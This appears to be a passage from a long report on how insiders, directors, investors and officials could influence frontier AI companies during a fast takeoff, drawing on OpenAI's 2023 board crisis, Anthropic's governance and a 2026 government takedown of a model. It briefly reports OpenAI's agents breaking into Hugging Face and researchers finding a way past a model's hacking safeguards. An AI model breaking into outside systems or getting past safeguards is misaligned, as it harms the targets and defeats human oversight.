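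Other commenters disputed how much of the company's computing power the ten could get. Shlegeris had imagined them having 3%. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, an equal share for ten of them is 1%. The commenter who had persuaded him to raise the figure to 3% argued that many of their requests, such as using AI to give managers better forecasts, would look reasonable for several reasons, so they would get more than an equal share.

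Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but lowered his estimate to about 0.3%. Safety teams use less computing power than the teams that make models more capable, and he expected the company to value their results less, because if it valued them more, other researchers would already be doing the work. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its own safety team and failed to deliver. At a company with a million AI chips, the ten people would have 30,000 chips under Shlegeris's 3% estimate and 3,000 under Shah's. Shah didn't think the gap mattered much, because 0.3% would be enough for useful research.

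Shah objected far more strongly to the idea that a safety measure could inconvenience nobody. He thought almost no useful measure would meet that standard, since even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it. A second commenter agreed, adding that most systems in a company only just work, so anyone who wants to change one has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Shah allowed one likely exception, reviewing the company's own use of AI after the fact, especially if the review also gave managers analysis they wanted. The reply was that he was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most.

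No one in this exchange had data, but Shah's objection seems right if we take "nobody" literally. The ten could still make progress by offering other teams something in return for the trouble. That takes skill at office politics, and the commenter who defended the higher figure agreed that at least some of the ten would need more of it than most AI safety researchers have. Shah thought a well-chosen ten might get 1% of the computing power, but saw no reason to assume they would be well chosen.

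The scenario also affects which company to join. One more worried employee adds most where there are few, so Shlegeris's argument favours a careless company over Anthropic, which already had many. Shlegeris expects far more worried people outside such a company than inside it, and suggests that the outsiders do research the ten insiders can bring in. If one careless company were clearly ahead, its more careful rivals might do more good by producing safety research that it would adopt than by perfecting their own models' safety. Research by outsiders or rivals would still need someone inside the careless company to take it up.

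### What inside information is worth

In 2026, Shlegeris roughly estimated the value of inside information in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which Anders edited. He imagines choosing between a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know some months later. He guesses that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the ball saw 2.5 months ahead.

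He estimated the number by judgement, after going through the kinds of things employees know. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, but he would like someone to do a proper survey. He thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about how companies train models to behave well, how they deal with problems, and which people make good decisions under pressure.

Early knowledge of what new models can do matters less to him, because companies now release models soon after training them. They used to wait much longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length, secret for ten months. He ranks technical secrets last, partly because open models aren't far behind closed ones.

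Shlegeris's estimate applies to himself, and he already talks to company researchers all the time. Someone without his contacts would learn much more by taking a job at a company. But an employee mostly learns about one company, and doesn't learn everything about it. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between what an outside researcher like him knows and what the chief executive knows. His estimate leaves out benefits other than information, such as early use of the newest models.

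For a well-connected researcher in 2026, information alone is a fairly weak reason to take the job. A takeoff could make it a much stronger one, since a 2.5-month delay would then cover far more progress. Staff might also gossip less. The delay could grow too, because a company sure of its lead would have less reason to release its best models and could keep them for its own research. The three unreleased models METR described at Anthropic suggest this may already be starting. California law works against such secrecy by requiring companies to report to the state every three months on risks from the AI they use internally.

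Only a small part of the staff might be well informed during takeoff. A company that hides its research from outsiders for fear of leaks may hide it from most employees too. Anyone who joins to be well informed is therefore also betting that the company will still trust them by then.

### Joining, staying or leaving

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years studying AI risk and related questions at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. At the time, he believed that the technology built by companies like Anthropic had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

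He gave several reasons for going anyway. The work suited his background, and he wanted direct experience of decisions he had long written about. He also thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a leading company is unusually well placed to share evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support regulation. He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing these things even when they would cripple its business. He thought one person could still do good by working there even if the company did more harm than good.

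Carlsmith worried that he was adding to a concentration of safety specialists at one company, and that his colleagues and his shares might gradually change his judgement, which is a form of capture. He accepted the shares for the time being. Before joining, he settled that he could write freely about AI in his own name and would need Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there. If the job still kept him from writing as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also planned his finances so that he could afford to leave. This is a sensible precaution for anyone who joins to gain influence, because a threat to resign is credible only if the employee can afford to carry it out.

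Jacob Coxon, who had similar fears, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years doing research there and at OpenAI. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

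Coxon's colleagues were already familiar with what he said. According to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), one Anthropic employee wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Six people told the newspaper that some AI workers were by then urging top executives to pause. That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that Saturday Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down.

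Coxon may not have caused any of this. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and Amodei could already have been working on his essay. But a resignation can get public attention that an internal memo can't. A person can resign only once, and Coxon's resignation was more effective because others who shared his view stayed. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and people still inside the companies could take the argument to their executives.

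Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. By that standard, leaving Anthropic matters less than leaving a company where you are one of ten safety staff. In his experience, most people who leave over safety do so because they found the company unpleasant to work in or thought they could do better research elsewhere, not as a protest. Another commenter replied that about six people had openly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A protest of this kind probably does most good when the person can change little more from inside and can tell the public something new.

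### Acting with colleagues

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the staff showed how much power AI company employees have when they act together. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, and he returned within days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and OpenAI could not have replaced them. They used their power to restore a chief executive, so staff who can defeat a board won't necessarily make a company more careful.

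In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), employees of several frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day after publication in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

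Mowshowitz credits the careful wording for the long list of names. People could sign if they thought a slowdown might one day be necessary, even if they didn't want one yet and disagreed about how bad the danger was. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* likewise notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause.

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea at once, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development*. Altman suggested in an interview the same day that the industry might have to control its pace. By November Anthropic had outside evaluators working inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law to limit how fast AI could improve itself. In a post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*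 (2026), he said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

The staff had made their request to the government, which has done less. It has agreed to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Trump still opposes a slowdown, and Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override his veto. Wiblin sees signs that protection for whistleblowers at AI companies might get that many votes. This protection would make dissent safer for the staff who remain.

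It is hard to say how much the letter contributed. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week earlier, so the companies were already under pressure. Several of the people with the power to slow down had signed the letter, and the signatories did not threaten to quit or strike. The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff can force a reluctant company to act, though it strongly suggests that many insiders are worried.

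Private pressure from a few researchers may achieve more. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026), published by Axios in October, describes it as a rebellion. 72news.ru's Russian summary, *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), attributes the researchers' power to their scarcity, since companies pay some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. Any deal the companies make with the Trump administration or each other reportedly needs their leading scientists' approval. The same researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI fired three employees for mishandling confidential information.

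Researchers can have some influence over AI companies even before they start work. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Amodei is also describing the success of his own strategy, so his account needs some independent support.

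Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that worried staff should stay and organise, because a company would have to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out. According to the essay, American law protects workers who act together over working conditions, even without a formal union. They could also strike over safety issues unrelated to their conditions, and although the law wouldn't protect them, being so hard to replace would give them some security.

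Organised staff might be able to agree on a slowdown across companies when their employers can't. The Irish Times reports that companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree to slow down. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that agreements between unions get less scrutiny, so OpenAI's staff could refuse to build a riskier kind of model if Anthropic's staff promised to refuse as well. Nobody has yet tried this on a large scale. The closest thing to a test is in London, where 1,200 Google DeepMind employees were about to vote on a union at the start of December 2026. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers mainly want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on military technology.

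### When AI can do the work

Researchers have this bargaining power only because they are hard to replace, and frontier AI companies are trying to automate AI research, so organisers would need to act before the companies succeed. Astral Codex Ten suggests automation as a good first issue for organisers, since even researchers who don't worry about misalignment may worry about their jobs.

The power that staff get from being able to strike could peak shortly before it nearly disappears. Suppose a strike stops all of a company's research for a month. At the old pace, the company loses a month of progress. If AI has doubled the pace but still needs people to direct it, the company loses as much progress as it used to make in two months, so the strikers have more power. Once AI can carry on without them, a strike would barely slow the research. A company that kept its newest models secret might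 know that this point was near before its staff did. OpenAI's own figures from October 2026 suggest that people are still central to its research, so a strike there would still slow it.

Small teams might fare better. With enough computing power, ten worried employees could direct thousands of AI agents and do far more than ten people can today. The dispute over whether they get 3% or 0.3% of the computing power would then matter much more than Shah thought in 2025, because nearly all of the labour would come from computing power. But the employees would keep their share only if the company's leaders still wanted them to have it.

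In Warsaw in September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement acted out the loss of bargaining power in a role-playing game organised by Sentient Futures, which is concerned with the future of animals and other sentient beings. Over three hours and four rounds, they played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, funders, journalists and advocates. The game began in January 2029, as China was spreading an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

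During the game, animal rights advocates organised a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly. After AGI arrived, the company no longer needed the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them.

Other AI company employees who cared about animals became extremely rich, and they gave hundreds of millions to the movement because funders of animal work had got to know them early on. The technology that made staff replaceable also made their shares valuable, so they lost influence as workers but gained it as donors. But after lobbying by the meat industry, the US government revoked or froze the non-profit status of some animal groups, and major funders stopped supporting animal rights organisations.

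The game can't show that any of this is likely. The staff lost their power because the scenario introduced an AGI that could replace them, so this result followed from an assumption. The generous donors were imaginary people played by leaders of the movement that would receive the money. Sentient Futures calls its starting forecast amateurish and says that the results aren't predictions. Its games repeatedly ended in conflict between the United States and China, but the repetition is little added evidence because the games developed from the same earlier exercise about an AI race.

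A role-play is more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan. An advocate who hoped sympathetic staff would strike during the transition would learn that the plan fails if AGI arrives before the strike, and could then consider calling the strike earlier or asking for something that would last after the strikers lost their jobs. One participant said the players representing animal groups were badly underprepared, and suggested testing real strategies in such games once the movement had developed them.

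There is some evidence for the donations, at least. An Anthropic employee has said that the company matches early employees' donations of shares three to one, on up to half of their shares. An advocate who befriends AI company staff might therefore gain more from their money than from their votes or strikes, and the money could still be useful after the staff had lost their jobs.

### Signs that an insider's influence is fading

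One comment on Shlegeris's post lists three ways the ten insiders could lose even their small influence. The company might stop information from passing between teams, so safety staff would have to ask each team to check its own risky work. It might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Or AI might let a few trusted people run the most important project in secret, while everyone else kept working at what was officially the same company. Leaders might do this to prevent leaks or to seize power.

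An insider would not easily spot these changes. Shah pointed out that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless the organisation works hard to prevent this, so one missed announcement means little. It would be more worrying if someone who used to try new models as soon as they were ready began to hear about them weeks later, or if the company didn't replace safety staff who left. A safety team's share of computing power, which can fall while the budget grows, is another useful sign and is easier to track than a manager's attitude.

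Invitations to meetings are a poor measure of influence because they only show access. A better measure is a list, updated every few months, of decisions that would have gone differently without you. If the list stays empty, the job may now provide little more than information and a salary, even if your colleagues are still friendly.

An insider who might resign in protest should decide in advance what would trigger it, as Carlsmith did with his public writing. Waiting makes the insider's knowledge less useful. If Shlegeris's estimate is roughly right, much of what a departing employee knows will be public or out of date within a few months. During a takeoff it could be out of date within weeks, and by then the company may have stopped telling them anything important.

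## Holding board seats, shares and written commitments

An employee has influence only as long as the company tolerates them. Control rights should be more durable, because a director can vote whether or not the chief executive likes them, and a contract that one management team signs also binds the next. People who expect a takeoff some years from now might therefore try to get these rights while companies are still willing to grant them.

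To use a formal right, its holder has to learn that there is something to object to, and a court or somebody else has to enforce the right before it's too late. If most of the company's value depends on staff who can leave and investors who can stop funding it, those people also have to accept the decision. OpenAI's directors had unusually strong legal powers in November 2023, but they lost a dispute with the company's staff and investors in under a week.

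### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year. The grant came with a board seat but no shares, because OpenAI was a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, took the seat, and he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from what OpenAI did with the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage careful analysis of future policy problems and research on preventing misalignment. Open Philanthropy also hoped to get to know top researchers and to make safety work more respectable.

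Open Philanthropy's case rested partly on an early version of the claim that a few actors would decide, though it didn't assume that takeoff would last only months. It thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It distrusted plans for more than ten years ahead, so it preferred to be close to an important company and react as things changed.

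One critic, Hoffman (2017), argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money wasn't significant to OpenAI, it must have wanted the public backing of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A commenter on the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reviewed the correspondence, also thought OpenAI hadn't needed the deal, and said Sam Altman would have loved Open Philanthropy to join but didn't mind if it declined. If so, Open Philanthropy was poorly placed to demand a permanent right.

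Karnofsky kept his seat, but his share of the votes halved as the board grew. According to OpenAI, he was one of four directors after Elon Musk left the board in February 2018. Loeber pieced together the later membership from tax filings and archived web pages, and counts eight directors at the end of 2020 in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 that the two were engaged and that Karnofsky shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. The personal ties that had helped Open Philanthropy and OpenAI talk to each other eventually led to his departure.

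Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked for Open Philanthropy, had joined the board that September. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take his seat. One of Loeber's readers replied that the deal for the seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could suggest a successor but not impose one, and Toner couldn't pass the seat on. If so, Open Philanthropy's right to the seat had expired before Toner joined, and someone with her background was on the board only because of goodwill.

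### The five days in November 2023

Three more directors left between January and July 2023, and the board did not replace them, reportedly because its members couldn't agree on whom to appoint. Six people remained: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three directors from outside the company (Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley). OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors, now four, to remove another director without warning or a formal meeting.

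Relations were already bad. Altman had tried to get Toner off the board after she co-wrote a paper criticising some of OpenAI's safety practices, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. In court in 2026, Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided his own concerns to her. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman, which he sent only to the independent directors, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

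On Friday, 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call, with a few minutes' notice, and removed Brockman as chairman. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid", but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had almost no warning. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

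On Saturday, investors began to press for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but missed the deadline for doing so.

On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the directors had appointed two days earlier, wanted to rehire him. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

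On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join them. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed.

**Tuesday.** The board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat.

During the crisis the directors also explored a merger with Anthropic, which would have given OpenAI's business to people they might have trusted more. The talks quickly collapsed. Marketing AI Institute reports that Sutskever blamed practical obstacles and recalled that the other directors, especially Toner, were much keener on the idea than he was. Toner publicly denied arranging the call with Anthropic and denied that the other directors had supported a merger.

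The directors never lost their legal power. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to review the firing, found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, though it also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors could choose who ran the company, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person. By Monday they could either reverse their decision or insist on it and control an almost empty company. Insisting would have done nothing for the board's purpose of making AI safe, because the researchers would have moved to Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority.

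Staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

### Whether the seat or its use was at fault

Some people conclude that the 2017 grant bought nothing that lasted. By the end of November 2023, nobody connected to the grant sat on OpenAI's board, and the company was not obliged to appoint another director who was. In March 2024 it returned Altman to the board and added three directors with experience running large organisations.

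In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, which is the right test but hard to apply to a director. The commenter who had reviewed the correspondence said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them, but admitted that it's hard to prove what would have happened without him. Karnofsky has described the deal as a seat for a few years at an important early stage, so he may not regard its expiry as a failure.

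Others think the directors had a useful power and wasted it. A commenter on *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* argued that the directors had a reason good enough to convince Sutskever, yet didn't explain it to the rest of the company, to its partners or even to Shear. Because of this silence, they lost their legitimacy inside and outside OpenAI, and in the end everything else. WilmerHale similarly criticized the directors for hurrying, giving important people no notice, and holding no full inquiry.

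Better preparation would surely have helped. The four directors could have had examples ready to publish and a successor who wanted the job. But giving notice would have been risky. Altman had already tried to remove Toner, and if he had won over even one of the four, the six-member board would have split three to three and the plan would have failed.

If the board had filled all three vacancies, the four directors would have needed another vote, because four votes are a majority on a board of six or seven but not on a board of eight or nine. Having a small board with few respected outsiders let them act, but it also left them exposed afterwards.

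Both criticisms are partly right. If we count Toner as Karnofsky's successor, the grant led to six years on the board and one of the four votes that dismissed a chief executive. That is a lot for $30 million, leaving aside whether the money also sped up AI. But the seat gave them no leverage over staff or investors, and more careful preparation would not have changed who could leave for Microsoft.

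The episode was not a test of whether a board can stop a dangerous AI project. Toner (2023) wrote when she resigned that the directors had wanted to be able to supervise the company, not to slow its work. WilmerHale found that concerns about safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. Staff who rebelled over an unexplained dismissal might react differently to evidence that a model was dangerous, especially after so many signed a letter about automated research in 2026.

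A takeoff could strengthen a board, because staff who threatened to leave would lose most of their leverage once AI could do their jobs. The directors could then dismiss a chief executive and keep the company running without the staff's consent. But they would depend on whoever could actually give the AI orders, and that might be the dismissed chief executive.

Toner and McCauley concluded that companies can't govern themselves. They argued in *The Economist* that OpenAI's experiment had not been enough to serve the public without regulation, as Anderson (2024) reports in *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. Lawfare published a different response to the same failure, proposing that companies keep internal overseers but do more to protect them from profit pressure and the ordinary company hierarchy.

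### DeepMind's ethics board and Tallinn's shares

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used the technology. Google agreed to the board but never publicly named its members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, similar to a non-profit's. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one.

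DeepMind's founders had the opposite problem from OpenAI's directors, because they had the loyalty of their staff but had sold legal control before settling any oversight that outsiders could check. Their bargaining power was greatest just before the sale, when Google wanted their signatures. Anyone seeking control rights from a company will probably also have the most bargaining power before handing over the money or the technology, so it makes sense to get the terms in writing first.

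Buying shares is another way to seek influence. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He hoped that being an investor would let him raise safety concerns with the people in charge. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that he thought the strategy had failed, and he worried that backing even a careful company added another competitor.

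A minority shareholder usually gets a hearing, and sometimes information, but can rarely block anything. The stake also shrinks each time the company raises money, unless its owner buys more. Suppose an investor owns 10% of a start-up that then goes through five funding rounds, and after each round the new shares make up 15% of the total. The investor ends up with

10% × 0.85⁵ ≈ 4.4%

An investor's shares may eventually be worth a fortune, which the investor can give away, but they give less control every year as the company issues new shares to raise money. An AI company raises the most money just as its decisions become most important. A contractual veto or a guaranteed board seat wouldn't be diluted in this way, so an investor who wants influence should ask for one of those, even if it means owning fewer shares.

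### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to avoid both OpenAI's dependence on a few directors and an ordinary company's dependence on its investors. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this was not enough because the legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the public.

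Anthropic therefore created a trust, designed for five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees own no part of the company, but they choose some of its directors and advise its board and management. Existing trustees pick new ones after consulting the company. Recently chosen trustees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has a background in law and international affairs.

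When Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board in 2026, the company announced that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority. The board has seven members, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, so the Trust has chosen at least four. Those four could outvote the others if they agreed, much as four directors did at OpenAI.

The trustees can choose directors they expect to be brave and replace them later, but they can't tell them how to vote when a model has just failed a test. The directors also rely on management for most of what they know. If they dismissed Amodei, they would risk losing the staff, the same problem that defeated OpenAI's board.

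A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this as a safeguard in case the arrangement went wrong, which is reasonable for an untested design. But it makes the Trust's powers least secure when investors object to how it uses them.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and were meant to protect the company's social mission. *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk* compares that arrangement, which it says ended in a meltdown, with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper advises regulators not to count on most firms to appoint guardians who can override investors, at least without a kill switch. Investors accept guardians more readily if they can remove the guardians' power, but they will be most tempted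 to do so when safety costs them the most money.

The Trust has yet to fight management in public, so we can only guess how strong it is. It looks stronger than a seat negotiated by one funder, because it doesn't lapse after three years or depend on one person's marriage. Most readers can't invest in it, though. They could only become a trustee or director, advise one, or persuade another company to set up a similar trust.

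### Promises by the company itself

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It publicly promised the team a share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Anyone worried about misalignment would have welcomed this promise, which also attracted public attention.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got the promised computing power and received far less through the company's ordinary quarterly budgets. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. Its co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that his team had at times struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded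 the team of about 25 people. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

The wording would have made the promise hard to enforce anyway. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the last year. A manager could have refused nearly any request in 2023 by claiming that the chips would come later.

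The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If a company starts with 100 units and quadruples its supply every year, it has 25,600 units after four years, and the 20 it promised are less than 0.1% of the total. A team that needed to study the newest models would have been short of chips even if OpenAI had kept its promise.

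What little the promise delivered seems to have depended on Sutskever personally. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue for its share. Most of them said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, when he stopped coming to work, but one disagreed, saying the problem had existed from the start.

The public heard about the shortfall ten months after the promise, when the team was already gone. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known of this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing it. The sources still spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs and others their shares.

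Anthropic's dropped pledge is a different case because the company changed the rule openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that pausing would not make the world safer if less careful companies carried on.

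That may well be true, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a pledge to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company. An outsider who had counted on the pledge as a lasting source of influence would have lost it less than three years after Anthropic first published the policy, before any takeoff.

Later in 2026 Anthropic paused or delayed some of its training, though the old pledge no longer required it to. Leaders can be careful without a written rule, and they can rewrite a rule they don't want to follow. A public commitment still gives worried staff something to quote in an argument, and it forces a company to admit when it has changed its mind. Under the new policy Anthropic publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may help outsiders spot a problem but give them no power over what the company does about it.

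### Questions to ask about any right

**Who can amend the commitment?** If the company can change it alone, it's about as reliable as the current leaders' intentions. A right that can't be changed without the holder's consent is better, but its strength depends on what happens if the holder resigns, has a conflict of interest or reaches the end of a term. Appointing new directors or issuing new shares can also weaken a right without changing its terms.

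If a written commitment is breached, someone should hear about it while it still matters and be able to speak without losing their job or savings. It helps if the commitment contains a number that two people would calculate the same way, like a share of each month's computing power. Outside evaluators who work inside the company might notice a breach sooner than a director who reads a quarterly summary.

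**Who enforces it within days?** Courts are slow. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, more than Open Philanthropy did. In August 2024, after an earlier suit in state court, he sued in federal court, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that in May 2026 the judge accepted an advisory jury's finding that he had sued too late and dismissed his claims. The federal case took 21 months, more than four times as long as the takeoff in the hypothetical company of 2031.

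A right to give or refuse consent is therefore more useful than a right to complain. If a training run can't start until a particular person approves it, that person doesn't need to win a lawsuit to stop it, and the company would have to break its own rules in front of its staff to go ahead without approval. The holder should also find out which engineers, investors or officials would back a refusal, and speak to them before needing their help.

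## Holding a post in government

A government can override a company's chief executive, board and contracts all at once. In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models from every customer, about a day after other companies complained about them. A government job is attractive to someone who wants influence during a fast takeoff because a few officials can act within hours under existing laws. It is also risky, because the officials who matter change often and a new president can dismiss many of them together.

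### How Washington shut down a model

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos 5 with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

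Officials spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it cut off all users, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

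Anthropic and the administration still disagree about whether the controls were necessary. Anthropic said the method had turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly after Amodei refused to cooperate, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic says that US officials helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, yet the administration tried to stop the model only after other companies complained. The administration could then move fast because it didn't need a new law. In a takeoff, officials could likewise let companies go ahead for months and then take over a decision in an afternoon.

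Few people could have predicted which law the Commerce Department would use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a 2018 law about exports of new technology, and treated using a model over the internet as an export. Three of the department's advisory opinions had led companies to believe that remote use of software didn't count as an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to control it. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls in less than three weeks.

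Export control is one of several powers that could make officials deciding actors.

| Power | What officials can do with it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950 | Put government orders ahead of a company's other customers | The president, usually through a cabinet secretary |
| Procurement | Stop buying from a company, and keep its products out of contractors' government work | The head of the department that is buying |
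| Export control | Require a licence before foreigners can receive or use a technology | The commerce secretary |
| Classification | Limit who may see government information, and keep some patent applications secret | The president and officials the president authorises |

None of these clearly lets a president run a company's research. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. That is quick for a court, but eight weeks would be more than a third of a five-month takeoff.

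### The dispute with the Pentagon

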